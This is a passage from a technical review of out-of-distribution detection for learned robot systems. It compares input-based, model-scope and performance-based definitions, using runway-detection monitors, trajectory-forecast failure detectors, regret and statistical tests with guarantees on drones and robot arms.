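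They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways the model had not trained on. A predicted box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. Many applications use 50%, so the threshold is a choice of tolerance. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The table gives the results as percentages of all images, except for the last column, which is the ratio of the other two.

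| Monitor | Model errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Share of alarms that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Training data | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the model would have been wrong on about 20% of them. On this test set, the operating-conditions and training-data monitors did barely better than that, and the model-scope monitor did almost twice as well. Together the three caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images that the model had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues see the nearly additive gains as a sign that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, because gains from random alarms would add up in much the same way. Dario and colleagues concede that rejecting so many images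 leaves availability too low for a safety-critical system.

Their other experiment supports keeping several monitors. They corrupted the same images with fog, blur, brightness and noise. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82% of the images. The training-data monitor rejected every one. The model-scope monitor rejected 13%, most of which the model had got right, and caught only about 6% of the errors. This is probably because it examines the boxes the model draws, so it has nothing to examine when the model doesn't find the runway. Dario and colleagues say more generally that a monitor that depends on the model's internals is affected by the same disturbances as the model.

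Fog had the opposite result. In the thickest fog the model was still right on 71% of the images, but the training-data monitor rejected 95% of them. Whether that is a bad result depends on the definition of OOD. A supporter of the input-based view would say the rejections were proper because the designers had no evidence about fog. Dario and colleagues accept the rejections because they consider such conditions rare, which may be true at some airports.

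Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use the term out-of-model-scope differently. Their network locates the corners of the runway in an image. They broke its internal activity down into 512 recurring patterns and checked which ones appeared at similar rates across four sources of runway images, such as a flight simulator and satellite maps. Those patterns are probably responses to the runway itself, and patterns confined to one or two sources are probably responses to visual style. They call an image out of scope when the runway patterns that the network relies on are missing, whether or not the network's answer is correct.

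A simple classifier that checked 34 of the 512 patterns reached an AUROC of 0.96, but it was distinguishing images with a runway in the frame from images cropped so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The patterns are therefore useful for detecting whether a runway is present, but the result doesn't show that they can be used to detect when the network has put a corner in the wrong place. Small errors matter here, since Valentin and colleagues say that an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, which they consider typically acceptable, but a tolerance of two pixels would leave a large share of the images outside the network's scope in Guérin and colleagues' sense.

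The share of a network's reliance that falls on runway patterns has also been a poor guide to accuracy so far. It was 82% for a network that started from pretrained weights and 80% for one trained from scratch, but the second network's mean error was much larger, at 7.4 pixels compared with 4.4.

### Equal errors, unequal consequences

Even a monitor that caught every model error would raise alarms that a robot doesn't need. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away. Failing to detect a nearby tree is much more likely to cause a collision, but both images are out-of-model-scope. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* made a similar point about unfamiliarity in 2018, that an OOD input does not by itself mean a situation is unsafe. Its method maps a strange image to the ordinary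 images it could correspond to and predicts from those, so uncertainty rises only if the strange part of the image matters for the task.

The clearest cases come from trajectory prediction, in which a model forecasts where other road users will go over the next few seconds so that a planner can choose the robot's path. Suppose the model forecasts that a car in the next lane will stay there. If the car instead moves three metres towards the robot, the robot may have to brake hard, but if it moves three metres away, the robot doesn't need to react. Bajcsy uses a similar pair in *System-Level Anomalies*, a lecture for a course on embodied AI safety, to show that two forecasts can have the same L2 error (the straight-line distance between forecast and outcome) even though only one leads to a system failure.

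Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detector that ignores harmless prediction errors. It uses the planner's cost function, which scores each moment of driving and gives higher values to worse or less safe situations. This cost differs from the cost of a whole rollout, which runs from 0 to 1. The forecasts of other cars imply a distribution of costs for each coming moment, and the detector compares the actual cost with that distribution when the moment arrives. If the actual cost lies in the top p of the distribution, say the top 5%, Farid and colleagues call it a p-quantile anomaly. A car that swerves towards the robot pushes the cost above what the forecasts implied, but one that swerves away does not.

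The detector has no formula for the distribution, so it draws M sample forecasts, computes the cost of each and sounds an alarm if at most n of the sampled costs are higher than the actual one. The probability of an alarm when there is no p-quantile anomaly is then at most

Σ (from i = 0 to n) of C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M − i)

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from M. For n = 0 this is (1 − p)^M. With p = 0.05, 59 samples bring it just below 5%, so a detector that sounds only when the actual cost is at least as high as all 59 sampled costs has a false alarm rate of at most 5%. No driving data is necessary to set it up.

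The bound on missed anomalies is 1 minus the bound on false alarms, or about 95% in this example, so only one of the two bounds can be useful at a time. Farid and colleagues attribute this limit to their analysis, not the detector, which did fairly well on both kinds of error in practice.

They tested the detector on 260 simulated driving scenarios containing 2,568 forecasts. A person labelled each forecast from plots of the predicted and actual paths, and judged 3.5% to contain an error that mattered for the task. The detector's AUROC was 0.946. A baseline that sounded an alarm when the actual path was improbable under the forecast, and so tracked whether the model was wrong, had an AUROC of 0.693. Two existing tests for a rise in cost reached 0.932 and 0.912. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking at cost, and the new method added a little more.

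The baseline flagged 58.5% of the forecasts on recordings of human drivers, even though none of the recordings contained a collision. Farid and colleagues' detector flagged about 5% or 6%. Predictions of human movement are often wrong, but the errors usually don't matter.

At its best threshold, the detector missed 7.9% of the harmful errors and gave false alarms on 8.4% of the other forecasts. Out of 1,000 forecasts with 35 harmful errors, that means about 32 correct alarms and 81 false ones. The guarantee also failed in one setting. With the threshold set to miss at most 5% of anomalies, the detector missed 13.9% of the errors that the person had labelled. The guarantee covers costs in the top 5% of the forecast distribution, but the person's idea of a harmful error was much broader and best matched roughly the top 35%. An engineer still has to decide how much extra cost should count as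 a failure, or collect labels, because the cost function doesn't specify it.

**Regret.** Forecasts can also do harm by making a robot too cautious. Suppose the model forecasts that a car will cut in, the robot brakes, and the car stays in its lane. The actual cost is lower than the forecast cost, so a detector that looks for surprisingly high costs stays silent, although the robot braked for nothing. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) uses regret instead, which compares what the robot did with the best it could have done. In the notation of Bajcsy's lecture, slightly simplified:

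regret = max over a of R(a, h, s) − R(a_exec, h, s)

Here R is the robot's reward, h is what the people around it actually did, s is the situation, and a_exec is the action the robot took. The first term is the reward of the best action in hindsight.

Some invented rewards show how this separates the cases. In each, the forecast is off by three metres.

| What happened | Reward received | Best reward in hindsight | Regret |
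|---|---|---|---|
| The robot kept its speed and the car cut in | 2 | 9, by slowing down | 7 |
| The robot kept its speed and the car moved away | 10 | 10, by keeping its speed | 0 |
| The robot braked and the car stayed in its lane | 6 | 10, by keeping its speed | 4 |

The forecasting error is the same size in all three cases. Farid and colleagues' detector would probably raise an alarm only in the first, because that is the only case where the actual cost is higher than the forecasts implied. A detector based on regret would also flag the third.

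Computing regret requires knowing what the other people did, so it can be used to sort recorded interactions but not to raise an alarm during one. Bajcsy's lecture presents this sorting as a way to choose data for retraining. A model that has to run quickly on a robot has limited capacity, and retraining it on every forecasting error could use up that capacity on behaviour that never affects the robot.

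Regret has weaknesses too. The formula holds other people's behaviour fixed while varying the robot's action, but a driver might not have cut in if the robot had slowed down earlier. The result also depends on the reward and the planner, so the same forecast can have high regret on one robot and none on another. Finally, regret measures only the loss that a better decision would have avoided. If a car runs a red light and every action open to the robot leads to an equally severe collision, the regret is zero.

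## The view that OOD means the robot does its task worse

Regret and planning cost measure how much a bad forecast harmed one decision. The performance-based definition applies the same idea to the whole task. It counts a robot as OOD if new conditions make it do its task worse, and it doesn't require finding out which component is at fault.

### Judging the whole robot

Machine-learning researchers usually study OOD data by measuring how far a model's accuracy falls on independent samples from a new distribution. Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists need a different measure, because a learned model is only one component of a robot, and the robot uses the model's outputs repeatedly in a closed loop. They want roboticists to judge the competence of the whole system, which they consider at three timescales. By this measure, missing a nearby tree is a worse error for a drone than missing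 a distant bird. Other components can also make up for a model's error, so a drone whose camera misses a tree might still avoid it with a distance sensor.

The shortest timescale is a single decision. A photo-tagging program can decline to label an image, but a flying drone must always do something next, so a monitor is useful only if the drone has a fallback. The fallback needs checking too, since a drone that lands because its object detector is unreliable might come down on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a monitor should draw on all the robot's sensors, including ones the model doesn't use.

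The middle timescale is one flight. The problem here is to tell consistent errors from sporadic ones and to work out how many missed detections in a row would cause a failure. The drone can also avoid aggressive manoeuvres in regions where it has little data, so that errors in its learned model of flight matter less.

The longest timescale covers months of deployment and retraining. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a household robot that engineers train on ten tasks for the best average performance. The engineers might accept poor floor-sweeping in return for better dishwasher-loading. The robot's average in the lab would be high, but it would do badly in a home where people mostly ask it to sweep, even if nothing in that home looked unusual.

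Sinha and colleagues also note that a reliable system rarely fails, even if its components often make errors. They use this to argue that a drone with little storage can't save recordings only after incidents, because it would collect too little data. Rare failures also make a drop in performance hard to measure, which matters when someone tries to turn the system-level view into a test.

The paper urges a perspective and gives no formal definition or formula that an engineer could use to decide whether a particular town is OOD for a particular drone. It sets out six research questions, such as whether a monitor can detect, before a failure occurs, that a system will perform poorly. It also warns that provable safety guarantees are virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because engineers can't identify everything in the environment that affects a learned component.

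### Comparing expected costs

Farid and colleagues had already given a formal definition in their 2021 paper, which came before their detector for trajectory forecasts. Let D be the distribution of environments in training, D′ the distribution at a new site, and C_D(π) the expected cost of policy π over environments from D. Then

D′ is OOD if C_D′(π) > C_D(π)

D′ is within distribution if C_D′(π) ≤ C_D(π)

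The foggy coastal town is OOD for the delivery drone by this definition, but that depends on the policy as well as the place. If the engineers retrain the drone on more foggy flights and its failure rate in both places drops to 1%, the town is then within distribution, although its weather hasn't changed. A site that is easier than the training sites is also within distribution, even if every image from it is new.

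A robot can be within distribution and still be unsafe. Under this definition, a drone that fails on half its flights in training and half its flights in a new town is within distribution there. An operator who cares about the absolute level of risk also needs a fixed limit on the failure rate.

The definition also counts any increase in the failure rate, so a town where it rises from 1.50% to 1.51% is OOD. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this by calling a shift harmful if it raises the expected loss by more than a tolerance the user chooses, and benign otherwise. With a training failure rate of 1.5% and a tolerance of one percentage point, a town would count only if the failure rate there were above 2.5%. Their work concerns predictive models rather than robots, but the comparison is the same. *Prediction-Powered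 Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harmful shift in essentially the same way.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from numerical rewards, had also tested directly for a drop in performance. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) compares a trained policy's rewards with a record of its earlier ones. The test uses the reward at each time step, not just the episode's total, and gives noisier steps less weight. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 4, the noisier one gets a quarter as much weight as the other. The test is the best possible if the rewards follow a normal distribution and fall by the same amount at every step. In simulated control problems, it detected deterioration faster and more often than three alternatives,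 sometimes by orders of magnitude.

Greenberg and Mannor set their alarm threshold by repeatedly resampling recorded episodes, which estimates the false alarm rate but doesn't strictly limit it. They used up to 10,000 episodes, though 300 were enough for reasonable results on one simulated robot. Farid and colleagues count this test as task-driven but note that it lacks the statistical guarantees they wanted.

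### Bounding the cost in training

Engineers don't know C_D(π) exactly. They have a training set S of m environments and the policy's average cost on them, C_S(π). This average is probably too low, because they chose the policy to do well on those environments. Farid and colleagues correct for this with a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and puts the true cost within a known margin of the measured one:

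C_D(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √R

R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m)

The "Bayes" part refers to a prior, P₀, a probability distribution over policies that the engineers choose before they look at S. After looking at S, they choose a new distribution P, draw one policy from it, and keep that policy. The term D₂(P‖P₀), the Rényi divergence, measures how far P has moved from P₀. If training rules out policies that held 99.9% of the prior probability and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, D₂ is ln 1000, or about 6.9.

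The margin √R shrinks as the training set grows. With D₂ = 6.9 and δ = 0.01, it is about 0.16 for 500 environments and about 0.037 for 10,000. Farid and colleagues train the policy to minimise C_S(π) + √R directly, which discourages moving far from the prior unless doing so lowers C_S(π) by more than it raises √R. Subtracting the same margin gives C_S(π) − √R, a lower bound on the expected cost in the training distribution.

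Most earlier PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the average cost of the policies in P. To compare that average with the cost at a new site, an operator would have to fly many different policies there. Farid and colleagues use a newer version that applies to the single policy drawn from P, so the operator can fly just the policy the drone uses.

PAC-Bayes is probably not essential, because the later steps need only some upper bound on the training cost. Podkopaev and Ramdas get theirs from labelled examples held out of training. For a robot, 500 held-out environments would give a margin of about 0.068 at the same 1% risk of error, using a standard inequality. The policy can't train on the held-out environments, which is a real drawback if each one is a physical test site. But this method would work for any policy, including a large vision-language-action model whose developers never chose a prior.

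### Testing a new site

The robot then performs n rollouts at the new site and measures their average cost, C_S′(π). C̄ is the upper bound on the training cost. If the average is well above C̄, either the site is OOD or the robot had bad luck in these n rollouts. The detector calculates how unlikely that bad luck would be.

Suppose the site is within distribution. Its expected cost is then at most the expected cost in training, which is at most C̄. So if the observed average exceeds C̄ by some amount τ, it exceeds its own expected value by at least τ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this. For n independent costs between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by τ or more is at most

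exp(−2nτ²)

This is an upper bound on the p-value, the probability of results at least this bad if the site is within distribution. The detector outputs OOD if the bound is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

Farid and colleagues' other test estimates how much the cost has risen. It subtracts from the observed average both the training bound and a margin for luck:

ΔC_O = C_S′(π) − γ − C̄, where γ = √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n))

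The training bound is false with probability at most δ, and the rollouts are so unrepresentative that the margin γ fails with probability at most δ′. So the true rise in cost is at least ΔC_O with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. For 95% confidence, Farid and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and δ′ to 0.04. If ΔC_O is above zero, the output is OOD.

ΔC_O is above zero exactly when exp(−2nτ²) is below δ′, so the confidence-interval test is the p-value test with a threshold of 0.04 instead of 0.05. The p-value test has the higher threshold because its 5% error allowance doesn't include the 1% risk that the training bound is wrong. This difference probably explains why the p-value test did slightly better in the paper's experiments.

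Both methods also test whether the site is within distribution, by checking whether the observed average cost is far enough below the lower bound on the training cost. If neither test succeeds, the detector outputs "unknown". Farid and colleagues prove that the detector can never output both OOD and within distribution for the same set of rollouts.

*Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and Majumdar, 2022) presented an earlier form of the method without the within-distribution test. The test is of limited use for a good policy. Suppose the lower bound on the training failure rate is 0.05. Even if every trial at the new site succeeds, γ must shrink to 0.05 before the detector can output "within distribution", which takes 644 trials at the same confidence level. If the lower bound is zero, no number of trials is enough. A robot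 that almost never fails can hardly do measurably better than it did in training, so for most sites the best result it can get is "unknown".

### How many failures it takes

These are the results for some possible sets of trials, with a training bound of 0.1, 95% confidence, and a cost of 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

| Failures | p-value bound | Lower bound on the rise in cost (ΔC_O) | Output of the confidence-interval test |
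|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 2 | 0.039 | 0.003 | OOD, barely |
| 3 in 3 | 0.008 | 0.167 | OOD |
| 4 in 10 | 0.165 | −0.101 | Unknown |
| 5 in 10 | 0.041 | −0.001 | Unknown, barely |
| 6 in 10 | 0.007 | 0.099 | OOD |

Three failures in three trials are enough to detect OOD, because a robot that fails at most 10% of the time would almost never fail all three. Four failures in ten are not enough, even though 40% is four times the training bound. The tests disagree only on five failures in ten, because the p-value bound there is between 0.04 and 0.05.

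The number of trials needed depends mostly on τ, the gap between the observed average cost and the training bound, because Hoeffding's inequality contains τ². For the p-value bound to reach 0.05, n has to be at least ln 20 / (2τ²), or about 1.5/τ². If the training bound is a 10% failure rate, about 17 trials could reveal a site where the robot fails 40% of the time (τ = 0.3), but a site where it fails 20% of the time (τ = 0.1) takes about 150 trials, 30 of which would be failures.

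Some of this is due to the inequality, not the data. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any cost between 0 and 1, so it doesn't take into account that these costs are all 0 or 1 and that failures are rare in training. A robot that fails 10% of the time has about a 1.3% chance of failing four or more times in ten, according to the exact binomial calculation. An engineer who used that calculation would call the site OOD. The exact calculation also reduces the 150 trials to about 40. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops a more efficient test for a closely related problem, comparing the success rates of two policies. The test adapts the number of trials to the difficulty of the comparison and comes close to the minimum possible.

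Better statistics can't remove the problem for a very reliable robot. Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 flights, and flying in a new city doubles this rate. With an exact test, the operator might need about 50,000 flights and ten crashes to detect the increase. With Hoeffding's inequality, the operator would need about 150 million flights. The method is better suited to large drops in performance, or to graded costs that measure near misses as well as crashes.

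### What the 5% covers

Farid and colleagues say that when their detector outputs OOD, the environments "may be" within distribution with a probability of at most δ + δ′, or 5% in this example. The theorem's probability is over repeated draws of the training set, the policy and the test rollouts, so if engineers repeated the whole procedure many times with a site that is within distribution, the detector would output OOD at most 5% of the time. The theorem does not show that any particular OOD verdict has a 95% chance of being correct, although the paper's wording is easy to read that way.

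The chance that an OOD verdict is wrong also depends on how common OOD sites are. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 sites, and the robot does worse at ten of them. The other 990 sites could produce up to about 50 false OOD verdicts. Even if the detector caught all ten of the sites where the robot does worse, as few as 17% of its OOD verdicts would be correct. In practice the proportion would probably be much higher, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and the actual false alarm rate is usually far below 5%.

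The guarantee for missed shifts only limits how often the detector outputs "within distribution" for a site that is OOD. An output of "unknown" doesn't count as an error whether or not the site is OOD, so a detector that always output "unknown" would satisfy both guarantees. An operator who treats "unknown" as permission to continue has no guarantee about missed shifts.

The guarantees also assume that someone fixes the number of trials in advance. If an operator instead checks after every flight and stops at the first OOD result, each check raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance rises more slowly when the operator tests a growing set of flights, because the tests share data.

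After each new result, Podkopaev and Ramdas's method recomputes a lower confidence bound on the loss in the new conditions. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the upper bound on the old loss plus the tolerance. The lower bounds are looser than ordinary ones so that, with high probability, they all hold at once. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The method remains valid if conditions drift during the monitoring, but each result must be independent of the others.

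Independence is the assumption that real flights are most likely to violate. The two Amazon drones that hit the same crane did not fail independently, but they would count as two failures in two trials, which is just enough for an OOD output in the table above. Ten flights on the same foggy morning would not be independent either. Sinha and colleagues regard detecting harmful shifts without assuming independence as a largely open problem. They say early methods detect shifts between task executions and not during long deployments, which fits Farid and colleagues' detector.

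### Mugs and bowls

Farid and colleagues first tested the detector on a robot arm that picks up mugs. An overhead camera gives the policy a depth map, an image in which each pixel is a distance, and the policy chooses one grasp position and angle. The cost is 0 if the arm lifts the mug 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it, and 1 otherwise. They trained the policy in simulation on 500 mugs and report a training bound of 0.1 with δ = 0.01. The printed formula for √R gives a margin of at least 0.14 for 500 environments, so they probably used a tighter version of the bound to get 0.1.

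In one experiment, Farid and colleagues started from the training setup, where the mugs stood within a square with sides of 10 cm, and enlarged the square in steps up to 60 cm. For each size, they drew 20 test sets of ten mugs. The evidence for OOD increased steadily as the policy's true cost rose. In tests with a real arm and ten mugs, the detector output OOD when the square had sides of 50 cm. In simulation, it also did so at 40 cm.

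In another experiment, the arm had to pick up bowls. The detector output OOD after only four bowls in simulation and three on the real arm, and it did not raise an alarm for new mugs from the training distribution. Farid and colleagues plotted the evidence after each grasp, and it crossed the threshold at those counts. An operator who stopped testing there would not strictly have the 5% guarantee, for the reason Podkopaev and Ramdas give.

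The bowl result shows that the detector can work with few trials when performance drops sharply, but it doesn't help to choose between the definitions. A bowl looks different from a mug in the depth map, so a reasonable novelty detector might also have caught the change, without needing three or four failed grasps first.

### The drone and the softmax baselines

The drone experiments show the difference between the definitions more clearly. The policy received a 50 by 50 pixel depth image and chose one of a set of recorded manoeuvres to get past a group of cylindrical obstacles. The cost depended on how close the drone came to an obstacle. With a threshold of 500 mm, a closest approach of 200 mm had a cost of 0.6, and staying at least 500 mm away had a cost of 0. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments to choose the prior and another 10,000 to train the final policy. Each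 training environment had nine obstacles and at least one gap wide enough to fly through.

They compared their detector with softmax confidence and MaxLogit, two baselines that use the policy's own outputs. MaxLogit uses the largest logit without turning the logits into probabilities. These methods suit this drone unusually well because its policy chooses from a fixed list of manoeuvres, as a classifier chooses from a list of labels.

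In one test, Farid and colleagues placed four obstacles at random. The policy did about as well as in training, with an expected cost 0.02 lower. Softmax confidence flagged 100% of the test sets as OOD, MaxLogit flagged 98.6%, and Farid and colleagues' detector flagged 0.1%.

Whether the baselines were wrong depends on the definition. Environments with four obstacles come from a different distribution than environments with nine, so a supporter of the input-based view could say that the baselines gave nearly perfect results. By the performance-based definition, almost all of these alarms were false. The baselines also flagged courses that were much easier than the training ones, where stopping the drone would have been hard to justify. They may have done so because an open course has several equally good routes. Farid and colleagues trained the prior to favour each manoeuvre according to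 its distance from the obstacles, so on an open course it spreads probability among the good routes and the largest probability is low.

The baselines also flagged more than 5% of test sets from the training distribution itself, which is a fault under any definition of OOD. But they detected a larger share of the courses that were only slightly harder than the training ones. Farid and colleagues' detector usually output "unknown" for these because each test set had only ten environments. An operator who worries more about missed shifts than false alarms might reasonably prefer the baselines for detecting small drops in performance.

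The confidence-interval test can be tuned for this kind of operator. Farid and colleagues raised the permitted rate of false OOD outputs from 5% to 90% and set the limit on false "within distribution" outputs at 10%. With ten trials, this reduces the margin γ for the OOD test from about 0.40 to about 0.08, so the detector responds to much smaller increases in cost. The 90% limit is high, but the actual false-alarm rate stayed below it, and for a drone over a crowd a needless landing may do much less harm than a crash.

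### Wind and a harder course

Farid and colleagues then flew a real drone in a room where a motion-capture system tracked the positions of the drone and the obstacles. They computed the depth image from those positions instead of using a camera. They ran ten flights in each setting.

In one setting, a fan blew air at up to about 5 metres per second across courses like those in training. Wind doesn't appear in a depth image, so a detector that uses only the image or the policy's outputs can't detect it. The task-based detector found more evidence for OOD as the wind speed increased, and it output OOD at full speed. With the fan off, it did not output OOD in any of ten flights, although the policy had trained only in simulation and had never flown a real drone before, which is a large change under the input-based definition. Those flights do not prove that the change was harmless, but any harm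 was too small for the detector to find.

The wind result is the paper's best evidence that cost can reveal a shift that the inputs don't. But it depends partly on the setup, in which the drone chose a whole manoeuvre from an image and then flew it without correction. If the drone took new images many times a second, they would show it drifting off course, and a detector that used those images, or an airspeed sensor, might detect the wind well before a collision.

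In another setting, Farid and colleagues narrowed the gaps between the obstacles. They describe these courses as harder and OOD, but the detector's confidence reached only 81%, below the required 95%, and ΔC_O was −0.11, so it output "unknown". It also did not output "OOD" on the easier courses, which had fewer obstacles.

By the arithmetic above, a confidence of 81% after ten flights means the average cost was about 0.29 above the training bound, which is a large deterioration. At that average, about 18 flights would have been enough. Ten were too few, even though the researchers had deliberately made the course harder.

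In all these experiments, the robot finishes its rollouts, including any failures, before the detector gives a result. That is acceptable for dropped bowls and for small drones in a laboratory. Farid and colleagues suggest future work on a version that uses predicted costs, so that a robot could be found OOD at a new site without first failing there.

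## Which changes should count

The definitions differ on four kinds of case. In the last column, "within distribution" means only that the expected cost has not risen.

| Situation | OOD as unlike the training data | OOD as a wrong model | OOD as a worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs look new but the robot does as well as before | OOD | In scope, if the model's outputs are right | Within distribution |
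| The average at a new site is good but a few rooms are disastrous | OOD only if those rooms look unfamiliar | Out of scope in those rooms, if a model error is the cause | Within distribution |
| The policy fails as often as it did in training | Not OOD | Out of scope wherever the model is wrong | Within distribution |
| Two robots work in the same kitchen | Same verdict if they share sensors and training data | Verdicts may differ | Verdicts may differ |

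### A change that does no harm

If the delivery drone starts landing on snow and its failure rate doesn't change, a novelty alarm over the snow is a false alarm under the performance-based definition. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that such alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run. They also think that covariate shift and label shift are the wrong categories for deciding when to raise an alarm, because either can be harmless. In one of their examples, the share of cases in one class falls from 70% to 30%, but a classifier that separates the classes well still works.

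Defenders of the input-based definition can reply that the operator doesn't yet know that the snow is harmless. After ten successful landings in ten attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

They can also reply that the safety margin may be thinner even if every landing succeeds. If the drone used to pass obstacles at a distance of 600 mm and now passes them at 350 mm, a cost that counts only collisions stays the same, but Farid and colleagues' graded cost, with its threshold of 500 mm, rises from 0 to 0.3. A defender of the performance-based view can therefore meet this objection by including the margin in the cost, if the robot can measure it and somebody thought to include it. Cost functions would probably not include ice building up on the propellers.

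Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pole in a simulated task where the policy has to keep a pendulum upright. The average reward could go up, but their reward-based test still detected a deterioration, because the reward fell at the time steps where it is usually most stable. They count this early detection as an advantage, since a slight change may grow into a damaging one. By Farid and colleagues' definition, though, an alarm is false if the average reward has gone up.

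*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) gives some evidence, from two robot policies, on how well unfamiliarity predicts harm. The researchers varied one factor of the environment at a time, ran an anomaly detector on the first image of each of 20 or more episodes, and predicted that the success rate would equal the share of images the detector did not flag. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.6 for one policy and 0.8 for the other, where 1 means that the predictions rank the factors in the correct order. The average error was about 20 percentage points for both. Novelty therefore helps identify which changes are worse, but an error of that size is too large to settle whether a particular change is harmless.

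Once a robot has landed well on snow all winter, the performance-based definition counts snow as in-distribution, which seems right to me. On the first snowy morning there are no earlier snow landings to judge by, and a novelty alarm may be the only warning available.

### An average that hides a disaster

Suppose a household robot has a 0.10 probability of failure in every room it trained in. At a new site, the probability is 0.05 in 95% of the rooms and 0.95 in the other 5%. The average is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, which is below 0.10, so the site counts as within distribution even though the robot almost always fails in one room out of twenty. More trials would not change this result, because the true average is lower.

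The engineers could choose a cost that penalises bad outcomes more heavily. If every rollout costs 0.05 in the ordinary rooms and 0.95 in the bad ones, squaring the cost gives an average of 0.01 in training and about 0.048 at the new site, which makes the site clearly OOD. But if each rollout costs either 0 or 1, and 0.95 is a failure rate, squaring changes nothing. The cost would then have to distinguish a dropped spoon from a collision with a child. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a set of checks that a robot's grasping policy must pass before deployment, does this with separate limits. A policy must succeed at least 92% of the time and have no collisions.

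The operator could test each room separately. Suppose for simplicity that the engineers know the training cost is exactly 0.10 and that the site has 20 rooms. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the operator would test each room at the 0.25% level. With the Hoeffding bound, four failures in four attempts are enough to declare a room OOD, and a robot that fails 95% of the time in a room has about an 81% chance of failing all four. Testing all 20 rooms would take 80 trials, which is feasible for a household robot.

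Real differences between subgroups of changes can be large. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that changes the world partway through a robot's task, one policy, Cosmos-Policy, had a success rate 18.2 percentage points lower with the changes than without them. The drop ranged from 4.6 to 35.8 points across the four families of change.

Somebody has to choose the subgroups, and this is difficult. Rooms are an obvious choice, but the robot may fail wherever there is a glass table, or whenever the sun is low. Subgroup tests also give the opposite result for the foggy coastal town. The drone is no worse there in clear weather or in fog than it was in training, and the average rises only because the town has more fog. Sinha and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a household robot that is poor at sweeping meets an owner who wants a lot of it. They recommend training for consistent performance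 across tasks, which would make the average less sensitive to the mix of tasks.

Another option is to compare the average cost over the worst few percent of rooms, called the conditional value at risk. For the worst 5% of rooms, it is 0.10 in training and 0.95 at the new site. At the new site it falls to 0.50 for the worst 10% and 0.14 for the worst half. The site is OOD for any share below 90%, so the exact share hardly matters in this example.

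The tail must be taken over rooms, not rollouts. If each rollout is scored 0 for success and 1 for failure, and 10% fail in training, the worst 5% of rollouts all score 1, so the measure is at its maximum before anything has changed. Measuring the tail over rooms requires several attempts in each of many rooms. Ten rooms chosen at random have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5%, and it takes 59 rooms to reduce that chance to 5%.

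The worst-5% measure also misses the change in the foggy town. The worst 5% of flights, ranked by the weather's failure rate, are foggy ones with a 10% failure rate both in training and in the town. Neither this measure nor the subgroup failure rates can replace the average, so an operator who worries about a worse average as well as a worse tail or subgroup would have to test for both and split the permitted false alarms between the tests.

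### Averages over time

Averaging over time can hide a week of poor performance, just as averaging over rooms can hide a room where the robot does poorly. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for tracking harmful shifts can have this problem because, when conditions drift, it tests the running risk, which is the average expected loss over all the data since monitoring began.

Suppose the drone fails on 2% of its flights, both in training and for its first 900 deliveries at a new site. The operator's tolerance is five percentage points, so the alarm level is 7%. Then the wind picks up and the drone starts failing half the time. After 100 windy flights and about 50 failures, the running risk is only 6.8%. It passes 7% on the 105th windy flight, and the alarm comes later still because the test uses a lower confidence bound.

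Podkopaev and Ramdas get round this by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. Tests that start when the wind picks up have no earlier successes to dilute the failures. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer limited to 5%, but the average time to a false alarm is still guaranteed to be at least 1/δ observations, where δ is the error rate of each test. With δ at 0.001, that is 1,000 flights. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops this kind of detector and shows that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the loss has risen, so a small deterioration can go undetected for a long time.

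Greenberg and Mannor instead check rewards over windows of recent episodes. In their tests on a simulated running robot, they did this 40 times per episode, using one window of the last 5 episodes and another of the last 50. With the short window they could quickly detect a 30% increase in the penalty for effort, but they needed the long window to detect a 10% increase.

Checking two windows 40 times per episode would produce many false alarms at an ordinary 5% threshold. To set a stricter one, the researchers draw whole episodes at random from the record of normal operation and string them together into a run. They apply every test to that run, keep the smallest p-value, and repeat. They then set the threshold so that only 5% of these smallest p-values fall below it. Drawing whole episodes preserves the relations between steps within each episode. In runs of 30 or 50 episodes, the actual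 false alarm rates came close to the intended 5% per run.

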